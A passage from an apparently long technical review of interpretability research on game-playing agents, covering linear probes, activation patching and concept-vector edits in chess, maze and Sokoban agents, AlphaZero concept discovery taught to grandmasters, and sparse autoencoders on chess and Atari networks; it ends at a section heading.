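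Jeon and colleagues divided the area around the car into an 8×8 grid and trained linear probes to predict which cell a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They also trained the same probes on the raw input, a baseline that the Blackjack and Dota 2 studies lack, and reported the difference in macro F1.

| Training scenes | Car reaches its goal | Gain for another vehicle, 1 s ahead | Gain for another vehicle, 4 s ahead | Gain for its own position, 1 s ahead | Gain for its own position, 4 s ahead |
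|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.221 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.200 | 0.157 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.056 | −0.008 | 0.289 | 0.277 |

The best driving agent's activations were no better than the raw input for predicting where another vehicle would be four seconds later. They were much better for predicting where the agent's own car would be, which depends on the policy's later actions. As in Pong, the agent became very good at its task while facts that seem essential to a person became no easier to read from its activations.

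Jeon and colleagues also edited the network's representation of other vehicles. The car's decoded plan changed in 37 of 58 cases, but they measured this with another probe rather than by letting the edited policy drive.

### Labels for facts and labels for strategy

Together, these simulators supplied positions, speeds, scores, the holder of a flag and the time until a tower falls. These are facts that a program can record without any judgement of what matters in the game. Stockfish's king safety term, by contrast, is a judgement of danger that the engine needed to choose its moves. A simulator only has to produce the next frame, so its programmers have no reason to define concepts such as a weak defence or a well-timed attack.

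Researchers can construct labels for strategy in other games, but it takes more work. Jaderberg and colleagues cut games into two-second pieces, described each step by 56 yes-or-no features, and had an algorithm sort the pieces into 32 clusters. They could then recognise some clusters as tactics, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Human players already knew that tactic, but no program existed to detect it. Blackjack is an exception among these environments because its strategy is well known and easy to write as code, but Jiang and colleagues used it to interpret their neurons afterwards, not as a source of labels.

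Model-free agents therefore lack labels for strategic concepts, though labels for facts about the game state are available. The missing strategic labels could explain why nobody has produced an equivalent of the AlphaZero study's king safety results for Dota 2. But a lack of labels cannot explain why Anand and colleagues' Atari labels, public since 2019, have been used mainly to evaluate encoders that were not trained to play.

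## Editing concepts inside an agent to test whether it uses them

Researchers have edited the activations of both AlphaZero-style and model-free agents, while keeping the input the same, to test whether the agents use concepts that a probe can read. The most complete test was on a model-free agent that plays Sokoban.

### Borrowed activations in chess and in a maze

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network of Leela Chess Zero considers future moves even without the engine's search. They chose tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without thinking ahead. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural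 networks* (2025), it has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to take only the current position as input, which makes altered positions easier to prepare.

In their edit, called activation patching, the researchers run the network on the puzzle and on an altered version of it. They then rerun the puzzle, replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered version. If the correct move becomes much less probable, that square held information the choice depends on. The usual measure is the fall in the correct move's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. If p drops from 0.8 to 0.2 (invented numbers), the log-odds fall by 2.77, from 1.39 to −1.39.

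The squares where pieces would land in certain later moves of the solution had an unusually large effect on the network's output. A network that only recognised patterns such as forks would be unlikely to store decisive information there. But look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles that the network had "forgotten", to test whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. According to their title, learned priors override look-ahead.

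On the model-free side, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. They found channels whose activations track the cheese's location, and replaced these activations with ones recorded in a different maze, where the cheese lay elsewhere. If the channels alone set the agent's destination, it should have headed for the cheese's location in the other maze. But when that location was the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right, where the goal used to be, so the channels cannot be the only influence on its direction. As in Leela, an older preference can override what the network represents about the current situation.

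Both edits copy everything that a square or a group of channels contains. To set one named concept to a chosen value, a researcher needs a concept vector, which is a direction in activation space that represents that value. Bush and colleagues used probes to find such vectors in a Sokoban agent, then used the vectors to change the agent's route.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

The Sokoban levels in this study have four boxes and four targets. The agent can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is permanently stuck, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The agent loses 0.01 points per step, gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

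Guez and colleagues (2019) designed the DRC agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Bush and colleagues trained a version whose three recurrent layers run three times before each action. After training with IMPALA on 250 million steps of play, it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

Guez and colleagues suspected that DRC agents plan, partly because the agents solved more levels when forced to stand still for the first few steps. The board does not change while they wait, so the improvement must come from the extra computation. But learned rules of thumb might also work better with more computation, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the agents plan.

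Reinforcement learning researchers usually define planning as the use of an explicit model, which excludes model-free agents. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They tested these three parts in turn, using probes, observations of how the decoded plans develop, and edits.

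### Labels from the agent's own later moves

The study is based on two concepts, each of which labels every square up, down, left, right or never. "Agent approach direction" is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. The researchers labelled each board after the episode ended, using what the agent went on to do.

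Take a small invented board, with the agent at a1, walls marked by #, and a room containing the boxes that opens off e1:

```
3   .  .  .  .  .
2   .  #  #  #  .
1   A  .  .  .  .
    a  b  c  d  e
```

The agent can reach e1 in four moves along the bottom row, or in eight by going up and around the wall. If it takes the short route and never comes back, b1, c1, d1 and e1 get the label "right", while a2, a3 and the rest of the long route get "never". The box labels work similarly. If the agent pushes a box from b1 to d1, b1 and c1 get "right", and d1 gets "never" because no box leaves it.

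Bush and colleagues trained probes on each layer's memory and on the raw board. The scores below are macro F1, calculated from the scores they report for each class.

| Concept and probe size | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction, one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent approach direction, nine squares | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push direction, one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
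| Box push direction, nine squares | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The one-square probe on the raw board predicts "never" for almost every square and scores zero on three of the four directions. The nine-square probe scores higher, but still far below the probes on the agent's memory.

The researchers also tested simpler labels that record whether the agent will visit a square but not from which side. These were only slightly easier to decode, so the network does seem to represent directions. They then tested whether the agent stores its plan as a timetable, such as "left now, up in two steps". Probes that read a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes given the raw board, although they had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes. A linear probe could have missed a timetable stored in another form, but the results suggest that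 this agent's plan is more like a set of directions tied to squares than a list of moves.

### Plans that improve while the agent waits

If the arrows are a plan in progress, they should become more accurate with more computation. Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra internal steps. At each internal step, they decoded the arrows and compared them with what the agent went on to do. The macro F1 rose over the 15 steps in every layer.

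Some improvement would be likely even without planning. The agent's memory is blank at the start of an episode, and its convolutions pass information mostly between neighboring squares, so any such network needs time to take in the whole board. A second experiment is more specific because its solutions depend on something far away. In these levels, one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target looks attractive but permanently blocks the corridor.

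The researchers built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half the levels at each length, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded plan at first led straight onto the near box. While the agent waited, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the plan changed and the agent pushed the near box out of the way.

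Pictures of decoded plans from other levels follow the same pattern. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and the agent replaces routes that turn out to be blocked. When the researchers added a wall across the planned route during play, the agent found another way in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it failed to use the shortcut in two of five examples. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they show what the process looks like but not how often it works.

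### Adding a concept vector to a square

A one-square probe scores each class by a weighted sum of the square's 32 activations. The weights for a class point in the direction that raises its score, and Bush and colleagues used them as the concept vector. To make the agent represent a square (x, y) as class k, they added the weights to its activations:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

On the small board, the researcher tries to make the agent take the long route. At every step, the researcher adds the "never" vector to b1, c1 and d1, the squares that belong only to the short route. The researcher also adds the "up" vector to a2, the first square of the long route, until the agent steps onto it.

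A simplified example has three activations per square instead of 32 and only three classes, whose vectors are (2, 0, 0) for "right", (0, 2, 0) for "up" and (0, 0, 2) for "never".

| Square | Activations before | Scores before (right, up, never) | Vector added | Activations after | Scores after (right, up, never) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | "never" | (1, 0, 2) | 2, 0, 4 |
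| a2 | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 2 | "up" | (0, 2, 1) | 0, 4, 2 |

The probe now outputs "never" at b1 and "up" at a2. This doesn't show that the agent uses the concept, because the edit was built to change the probe's output. The test is whether the agent completes the long route itself, since the edit did not touch a3, b3 or any other square on that route. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded arrows trace the long route four steps into the episode, and the agent then follows it.

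### Success rates and the random-vector control

The researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, then rotated and reflected them to get 200. They used the box vectors on another 200 levels, in which three boxes stand next to targets and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated each edit with random vectors of similar length. The figures are percentages of levels, averaged over five sets of vectors, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

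| Edited layer | Agent path, probe vectors | Agent path, random vectors | Box path, probe vectors | Box path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely from one set to the next, probably because of how the levels are designed. There are only two routes, and the edit disturbs every square of the short one, so a vector that makes those squares unattractive in any way can send the agent down the other. The clearest result is therefore the box edit in layer 3, where the probe's vectors succeeded about 20 times as often as random ones.

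The results of leaving out the "never" part of the edit, which marks squares to avoid, support this reading. Success fell in both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's own path than for the boxes' paths. Marking squares to avoid accounted for much of the edit's effect when the agent chose where to walk, while the directional vector mattered more when it chose where to push a box. Weak vectors did not change the plan, and very strong ones disrupted the agent's behaviour altogether.

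A further experiment used edits to improve the agent's play on 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without waiting steps. The researchers added the "agent" vector for stepping into the corridor, the "box" vector for pushing the near box aside, or both. With suitable layers and strengths, the agent solved levels that it otherwise always failed. Random damage to a network can easily make it take a worse route but is unlikely to make it avoid a trap, so this is stronger evidence that the vectors represent the concepts identified by the probes.

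The effect of an edit also depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path worked well, but editing the box's path worked no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. Probes had read both concepts well from both layers, so their scores did not reveal this difference.

### A more precise edit on harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC agent of the same design for 2 billion steps and studied it in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Sokoban is therefore the only model-free environment where two studies have examined the same concepts in separately trained networks. The research groups overlap, however, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-authored both papers.

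They objected to the simple edit because adding a vector always pushes the activations by the same amount, whatever they were before. Suppose the activations at b1 were (3, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0). The score for "right" would be 6, and adding the "never" vector would raise the score for "never" only to 4, so the probe would still read "right". Taufeeque and colleagues instead choose the target score α and make the smallest change that reaches it:

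$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here h is the list of activations and p is the probe's vector for the desired class. The edit also sets the scores of the other classes to zero. With α = 10, the edit at b1 adds (0, 0, 5) and removes the 3 in the first position. The result is (0, 0, 5), which scores 10 for "never" and 0 for "right", however strongly the network favoured "right" before.

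They also objected to the test levels, which they called toy levels because most need no long-term planning. Their own tests used the hard levels of a standard collection, where they report that the simple edit had no visible effect. They measured how often the agent's next action changed in the way the edit called for.

| Concept edited | Probe's F1 (%) | Average success of the edit (%) | Success in the best case (%) |
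|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's next move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |

The average is low partly because the agent tends not to follow bad instructions. For example, it often does not push a box against a wall if it would later have to get the box away from there. To account for this, the best-case score counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious dead end. This is lenient, since each edit gets three chances.

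Edits to the agent's path succeeded in over 90% of the handmade levels in the earlier study, but in 7% of cases on hard levels. In the handmade levels, the agent only had to choose between two ways of walking to the boxes. In a hard level, it walks mostly to set up the next push, and Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from a few levels of their own that it follows its box plan first and uses the path information as secondary guidance. In most cases, it also returned to a better plan as soon as they stopped editing. The earlier study's high success rates therefore depend on levels in which the edited concept was the one that mattered.

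The same study explains why standing still helps. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step loses it points. The F1 score of its decoded plan rose by 0.96 points per step during these circles and by 0.60 at other times. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers infer that the agent circles to gain computing time.

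The two studies disagree about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues describe the process as a form of search, in which the agent compares and evaluates possible plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate value attached to each candidate plan and found none. They also found that the waiting time a level required did not depend on how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent refines a plan by rules of thumb without explicitly searching.

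### Reading the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Garriga-Alonso and two colleagues, settles part of that disagreement by examining the network's weights. It finds that 59 of the 96 channels in the agent's hidden state (32 in each of three layers) store parts of the plan directly. When one of these "path channels" is active on a square, a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others moves up to about 50 steps away, so the network can store two pushes in different directions for the same square.

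To test the labels, the researchers removed channels' memory of earlier steps but kept their response to the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%. Editing 37 path channels picked at random still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

They then edited channels directly and scored the results with the same lenient measure as before. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for the probe's vectors, a difference within the margins of error. For the agent's own movement, channel edits did much better, succeeding 53.2% of the time against 20.7%. The researchers argue that a probe gives weight both to channels that carry the plan and to channels that merely correlate with it, so its vector only approximates the true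 one. The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing channels that feed the next action straight into the output layers. That score is weak evidence about planning, because editing those channels is close to changing the action directly.

The network extends its plan through convolutions, whose weights are called kernels. In a "push right" channel, one kernel copies activation from a square to its right-hand neighbour, and another copies it to the left. The first extends a route forwards from a box, and the second extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation to the channel for a different direction, which produces a turn. At walls, the channel's activation becomes negative, and the same kernels spread the negative values back along the route, erasing it. Where channels for two directions are active on the same square, they suppress each other until the stronger one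 dominates.

This account predicts what particular edits should do, and several predictions held:

- Forcing the negative values at a wall to be positive stopped the agent from giving up a blocked route, and the plan ran through the wall. Over many levels, the edit kept such routes alive in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones.
- Multiplying the kernels' weights by 1.2 kept plans from fading with distance. The agent had failed on zigzag levels of 16×16 squares or more, and with the stronger kernels it solved them up to 25×25.
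- When the researchers started the agent with two half-finished routes, each two squares short of completion, it chose the one of 13 squares over the one of 7. It normally prefers short routes only because they connect first.

The kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, so the researchers describe them as part of a learned model of the game, although the agent wasn't explicitly trained to build one. As in search, the network develops alternatives and chooses between them, but it ranks them by strength of activation rather than by calculating their value separately. The same structures appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts. The explanation is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear meaning and nobody yet knows how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

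### How far the Sokoban result reaches

Sokoban is like chess in that it is played on a grid, the agent sees the whole board, and the rules involve no chance. But researchers can use it to look for plans in an agent with no built-in search, and they found longer plans than the few moves of look-ahead reported in chess networks. Experiments in Sokoban don't test what happens when the input is a camera image or part of the world is hidden.

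The DRC agent also suits the puzzle well, because its memory has the shape of the board and it gets several internal steps per move. Bush and colleagues therefore examined three other networks. One DRC agent had a single layer that ran nine times per move, and another had nine layers that ran once, like an ordinary recurrent network. The third was their residual network, which has no memory, and their results on it are preliminary. In all three, probes decoded both concepts and edits changed the agent's route, though the vectors had to be four times as strong for the nine-layer agent and the residual network.

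In these networks, a probe's score poorly predicts the effect of an edit. In the nine-layer agent, probes detected the box concept slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits to the box's path worked far better in layer 6. In the residual network, edits were very successful in the first layer, although the concepts were harder to detect there than in later layers. The researchers suggest that a network may form its plan in one place and keep copies in others, where edits have little effect.

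Taufeeque and colleagues also found a decodable plan in a residual network. A probe on all its layers reached an F1 of 84.5%, close to the result for their DRC agent. The residual network has no memory and recomputes its plan at every step, so waiting does not improve the plan.

The results transferred less well to a different game than to a different network. The researchers trained a DRC agent for 250 million transitions on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. The concept that had worked in Sokoban, the direction of the agent's next visit to each square, was barely decodable. A version limited to the next 16 steps was easier to decode, though its scores were still fairly low.

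Moving ghosts probably explain some of this. The agent has to change its route as they move, so labels based on what it eventually did are a poor record of what it intended earlier. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent plans towards a particular object, such as a power pill or an edible ghost, and that the concepts they probed for only correlate with the ones it uses. They made no edits in this game, so they cannot say whether the agent relies on what the probes found.

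They conclude that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They propose extending the method to the Atari game Breakout. A researcher would label each brick by whether the agent removes it within its next ten hits, probe for that label, and check whether a planned hole grows from the bottom of the wall to the top. Finally, the researcher would add the concept vector at a chosen part of the wall and see whether the agent digs there. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel on the screen to test the claim that agents aim for a tunnel, and this edit would test the same claim by changing the network's activations.

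## Finding concepts without labels

A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already defined, and outside chess few people have written definitions of strategy that a program can apply. Label-free methods first extract directions or groups from a network's activations, and people then decide what these represent. Alongside their probes, McGrath and colleagues tried one such method on AlphaZero, a matrix factorisation that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. People could interpret several of the patterns. If label-free methods work equally well on model-free agents, the lack of strategic labels should matter much less.

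### Comparing the lines a search chose and rejected

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. No label function can exist for such knowledge, so they took their evidence from the search tree. When AlphaZero considers a position, its tree contains the line of play it rates best and other lines it explored and rated worse. If some concept motivates the chosen plan, one direction in activation space should score higher along the chosen line than along the worse ones. To find that direction, the researchers solve

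$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}^+_{t} \ge \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}^-_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here **v** is the concept vector for one layer, and $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ is that layer's activations t moves along the chosen line. $\mathbf{z}^-_{t,j}$ is the same for a worse line that branches off at move j. T is the length of the chosen line, and the last branch starts five moves before the end. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights favours a sparse vector, with most weights at zero. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

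The researchers ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

An invented layer with three activations shows how the method works. An all-zero vector would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a solver also needs a margin, which in this example requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher after each move.

| Position | Activations | Score with **v** = (0.5, 0, 0) |
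|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, after move 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 1.5 |
| Worse line, after move 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Chosen line, after move 2 | (4, 0, 2) | 2.0 |
| Worse line, after move 2 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.5 |

Only the first activation distinguishes the two lines throughout. The second is higher on the chosen line after move 1 but lower after move 2, and the third does the reverse, so neither gets any weight.

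The real layers have 16,384 activations, far more than the constraints that one position supplies. Some vector will therefore almost always fit them, so finding one is not evidence of a concept. The evidence has to come from what the vector does on other positions.

To favour knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late, the researchers also kept only positions from its games in which two versions 75 Elo points apart preferred different moves. To choose layers, they ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In the last shared layer, activations covered 8,269 directions for positions from AlphaZero's own games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. There was a similar gap in the policy layer but not in the raw input (728 against 730), so the difference arises inside the network.

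### Testing whether a vector is teachable and new

To test a vector, Schut and colleagues collect its prototypes, which are other positions where the vector scores higher along the chosen line than along a worse one. For the student, they use the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that picks the final network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They train it to copy the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and test it on the rest.

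This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. For the remaining concepts, a student learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so prototypes may help partly because they are instructive positions in general.

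The second filter tests novelty. The researchers compute a set of basis directions $\mathbf{u}^h_i$ from the activations on human games and another set $\mathbf{u}^a_i$ from AlphaZero's games. They then compare how well k directions from each set can rebuild the concept vector:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i \mathbf{u}^h_i \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i \mathbf{u}^a_i \Big\rVert^2$$

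A positive score means the human games rebuild the vector less well than AlphaZero's games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. The score measures how human and AlphaZero games differ inside AlphaZero's network, so a concept could pass because it rarely comes up in human games, even if grandmasters understand it.

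### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same ones. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

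| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their results imply at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. At 0.32, the average gain would still be about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

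The experiment with students had a control group that learned from random positions, but the experiment with grandmasters did not, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because the first round taught them to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this and call the result a proof of concept.

In a puzzle for one of the concepts the method found, a grandmaster developed the bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster called a plan based on the same concept "not natural".

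The researchers describe this concept only loosely, as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic goals. They admit that it is not immediately clear what its puzzles have in common. To understand it better, they fitted a graph linking it to human-labelled concepts and found a positive link to Stockfish's term for space. The method can therefore find and test a concept without human labels, but the researchers still used those labels to explain it.

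### What a model-free agent would need instead

AlphaZero's search produces the worse lines as a by-product of choosing a move. A model-free agent has no search tree, but its researchers may have a simulator. With an actor-critic agent in Sokoban, for example, a researcher could save the game state and let the agent play 20 moves. The researcher would then restore the saved state, force a different first move, and let the agent continue. The activations from the two runs would replace $\mathbf{z}^+$ and $\mathbf{z}^-$. The rewards from each run, plus the critic's estimate of the run's final state, would show which run was better.

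A deep Q-network makes part of this easier because it already estimates the value of every action. A researcher could skip states where its two best actions score almost the same, just as Schut and colleagues skip lines that the search rated about equally.

The substitute requires returning the environment to a saved state, which is possible in Sokoban and Atari games but not with a physical robot. If the environment involves chance, each branch needs many runs. A forced move may also take the agent into states it would never reach by itself, where its value estimates are least reliable.

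The most important difference is that AlphaZero's search evaluated the worse lines before it chose a move, whereas the researcher would choose the alternatives for a model-free agent. A vector found by contrasting the agent's choices with those alternatives would separate better outcomes from worse ones, but would not show that the agent had compared them. Schut and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to other systems, but they did not test it on any.

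### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder needs only a large collection of activations, not contrasts. It is useful because single units are often hard to interpret. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a direction that spans many units, which is called superposition. One unit may then respond to several unrelated concepts.

The autoencoder rewrites a list of activations **h** as a longer list of features **a**, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds **h** from them:

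$$\mathbf{a} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets **b** to make $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ as close as possible to **h**. Because only K features can be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs **h** best if each feature stands for something that recurs in the data. Each feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in activation space and so serves as a concept vector.

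Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), offsets of zero and K = 1. The activations (3, 4) score 3, 4 and 5 on the three directions. Because K = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the third feature, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. Either unit alone would be ambiguous, because the first is active for both the first and third features, and the second for both the second and third.

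This procedure does not require a board, a search tree or a list of concepts. It produces numbered features, and researchers still have to find out what each one means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The features also need intervention tests, as probes do, because an accurate reconstruction does not show that the network uses them.

### Sparse features in a chess transformer

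*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed label-free study of a chess engine. It decomposes the network of Leela Chess Zero, which plays at grandmaster level even without search.

The researchers replaced the network's computations with sparse approximations, rather than only describing its activations. A transformer alternates between attention modules, which move information between squares, and small dense networks, which process each square separately. For each dense network, they trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that takes the module's input and predicts its output through a few active features. They trained a sparse version of attention to do the same for the attention modules. The training data was 12.5 million positions (800 million squares) from human games on Lichess.

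To name a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active, then wrote a rule that a program could check. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule where the feature is active.

| Meaning given to the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| A pawn can capture the opponent's piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
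| The network's preferred move ends here | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The queens can be exchanged here | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| The opponent's queen threatens checkmate in one move here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The network's preferred move starts here | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall figures to feature splitting, in which a decomposition divides one human concept among several narrower features. Measuring the combined recall of the related features would test this. A precision of 67% is probably far above chance for a threat as rare as checkmate in one move, but a third of that feature's activations do not fit its description. The researchers chose the listed features as examples, so the figures do not show what proportion of all features would fit a simple rule.

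Three chess players also rated features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked, without knowing the type of feature. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73, and single units of the original network 2.05. This is good evidence that the decomposition produced features that are more coherent than the original units. The raters' Elo ranged from over 1000 to over 2100, so they could have missed subtle patterns.

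The researchers then removed features one at a time and measured how the probability of a move and the activity of later features changed. In one position, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing features showed how the network passes on information about the bishop that supports the queen. The researchers traced the low probability of checkmate to features that give too much weight to a defensive role connected with a pawn. This goes beyond probing because it links several concepts in order and explains a particular mistake.

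Chess also made this label-free method much easier to check. The rules for naming features are programs that compute facts from a position, like McGrath and colleagues' concept functions, but researchers apply them after finding the features instead of before.

### A sparse autoencoder on a deep Q-network

DuPlessie (2026) describes *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* as the first application of sparse autoencoders to deep Q-networks. DuPlessie trained 24 of these model-free agents, which learned the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man from pixels and rewards over 20,000 games. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411. Each agent had its own autoencoder, which reconstructed the activations of a 512-unit layer using 2,048 features, with 50 active at a time.

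DuPlessie inspected features by hand, checking whether the frames that activated a feature had something in common and whether its effect on the agent's choice made sense for those frames. Feature 748 was most active when the player left the bottom-right corner after collecting a power-up. It discouraged moves down and to the right, where few points remained. Feature 63 was active in two unrelated situations, when the player was heading for a power-up and when a ghost was within reach. Among features that were active neither too often nor too rarely, most made sense, but a large minority did not.

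Between 70% and 85% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in 2,500 test games. DuPlessie cites figures of 10% to 50% for dead and nearly dead features together in earlier work. In 17 of the 24 autoencoders, fewer features were ever active than the 512 units in the original layer. This affects interpretation as well as efficiency, because with 50 features active on every frame and fewer than 512 alive, the average live feature is active on about 10% of frames or more. DuPlessie considers features too common to interpret at roughly that level.

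One explanation is that a small agent in a simple game needs few concepts. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some support. Its PPO agents that trained all their layers relied on 51 active neurons in a layer whose output varied along only about 3.6 effective dimensions, which leaves an autoencoder little to separate. But PPO is a different algorithm, and poor training of the autoencoder can also leave features dead.

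Feature 63 is a problem for the first explanation because it merges two situations into one feature. DuPlessie points out that the usual cause would be an autoencoder that is too small, but that cannot be the reason here, since this one had over a thousand unused features.

DuPlessie also found that the agents with a moderate number of live features played best. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 agents explains 33% of the variation in their scores (p = 0.015). The pattern is suggestive, but 24 agents of one design in one game are too little evidence for using feature counts to measure skill.

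### Guessing a hidden rule

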